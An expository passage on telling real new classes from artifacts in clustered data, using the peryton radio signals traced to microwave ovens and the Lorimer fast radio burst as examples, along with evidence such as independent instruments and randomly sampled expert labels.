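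They then tried to make perytons by heating mugs of water in the observatory's ovens. Early tests were inconclusive, but on 17 March they opened the staff kitchen's oven before it had finished. This produced three perytons, with DMs between 399 and 411, at exactly the moments when the door opened. The oven in the visitors' centre produced six more, with DMs between 189 and 260, which explained the second group.

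The perytons' timing supported this explanation, since they occurred mainly in office hours and peaked around lunch. Sixteen of the 46 came within seven minutes on one day in 1998. Eight of the 15 gaps between them were 22 seconds, give or take 0.3, which is how often the kitchen oven switches its power on and off at reduced settings. Petroff and colleagues could not reproduce that episode with the door closed, and suspect that some foil had caught in the door. A stream method with a minimum cluster size of ten could have declared a new class from that episode alone.

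The perytons were therefore alike because they had a common source, as the argument from likeness predicts. It would have been a mistake to assume that noise can't have a common source.

The same investigation ruled out the ovens as the source of the Lorimer burst. The telescope's dish had blocked the line of sight to the kitchen. The visitors' centre was in view, but its oven produced the wrong DM, and the building was closed when the burst arrived at 5:50 in the morning. The burst had also appeared in only four of the telescope's 13 beams, as a signal from one point in the sky should, while a peryton normally appears in all of them.

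Ruling out the ovens didn't rule out every other kind of interference, but similar bursts provided further support. In 2013, astronomers at Parkes reported four more, and their finer equipment showed that the delays closely followed the expected law. The Arecibo telescope then detected the first burst found at another site. The source of that burst flashed again in 2015, and astronomers later traced it to a distant galaxy. By 2024, they knew of several thousand fast radio bursts.

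Lorimer and colleagues estimated their true rate at a few thousand a day over the whole sky. The class had seemed rare because telescopes watch only a small part of the sky and few searches had looked for single flashes. So the number of members in a sample can be a poor guide to how common a class is.

### Evidence other than cluster size

**Tracing the cause** provides the strongest evidence that a class is false. If the ecologist suspects that a calliper sticks at 38 mm, she can use it to measure a moth she knows is 32 mm long. A reading of 38 would explain the cluster, much as opening the oven door explained the perytons. A correct reading would be less conclusive, because the fault might be intermittent. The kitchen and visitors' centre ovens produced perytons only about half the time.

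Knowing who made each observation, when and where, can help researchers choose which cause to test. If five volunteers measure equally many moths, three unrelated records have a 4 percent chance of all coming from the same volunteer. If all three did, that would justify checking the volunteer's calliper, but it wouldn't prove a fault, because a real species might fly on only one night, when that volunteer was on duty.

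**An independent instrument** helps because it is unlikely to have the same fault. The ecologist could remeasure the three newcomers with another calliper, or compare their DNA with that of the known species. Repeating the measurement with the first calliper could reproduce the error.

**Quality checks** such as Robust-GCD's image statistics can examine far more observations than a person can, but they can also reject the best examples of a new class. The Lorimer burst was so strong in one beam that it saturated the equipment, and the software wrongly marked it as interference. Lorimer and Bailes found it in that beam only when they looked at the data again. A check should therefore mark a suspicious record but keep it, so that someone can still reverse the decision.

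**An expert's labels for a few members** can test a whole cluster. Suppose a moth specialist examines five members chosen at random and finds that all five belong to the same undescribed species. If no more than half the cluster belonged to that species, this would happen at most about 3 percent of the time. Five labels would almost certainly have exposed the worst cluster that Pisante and Formentin's system accepted. Only about one request in five had the main intent, so the chance that five random requests would all have it is about one in 3,000.

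The cluster members shown to the specialist must be chosen at random, because the cluster would look purer than it is if the specialist saw only those closest to the centre. The specialist also needs the option of answering "faulty record". Without it, they would have to label the jammed calliper's readings as either a known species or a new one.

A single observation leaves nothing to sample, and the other kinds of evidence may be gone before anyone looks for them. In 1980, two astronomers reported radio pulses from the direction of the galaxy M87. Later searches found no more, and according to Lorimer and colleagues, nobody has established whether the pulses came from the galaxy or from interference.
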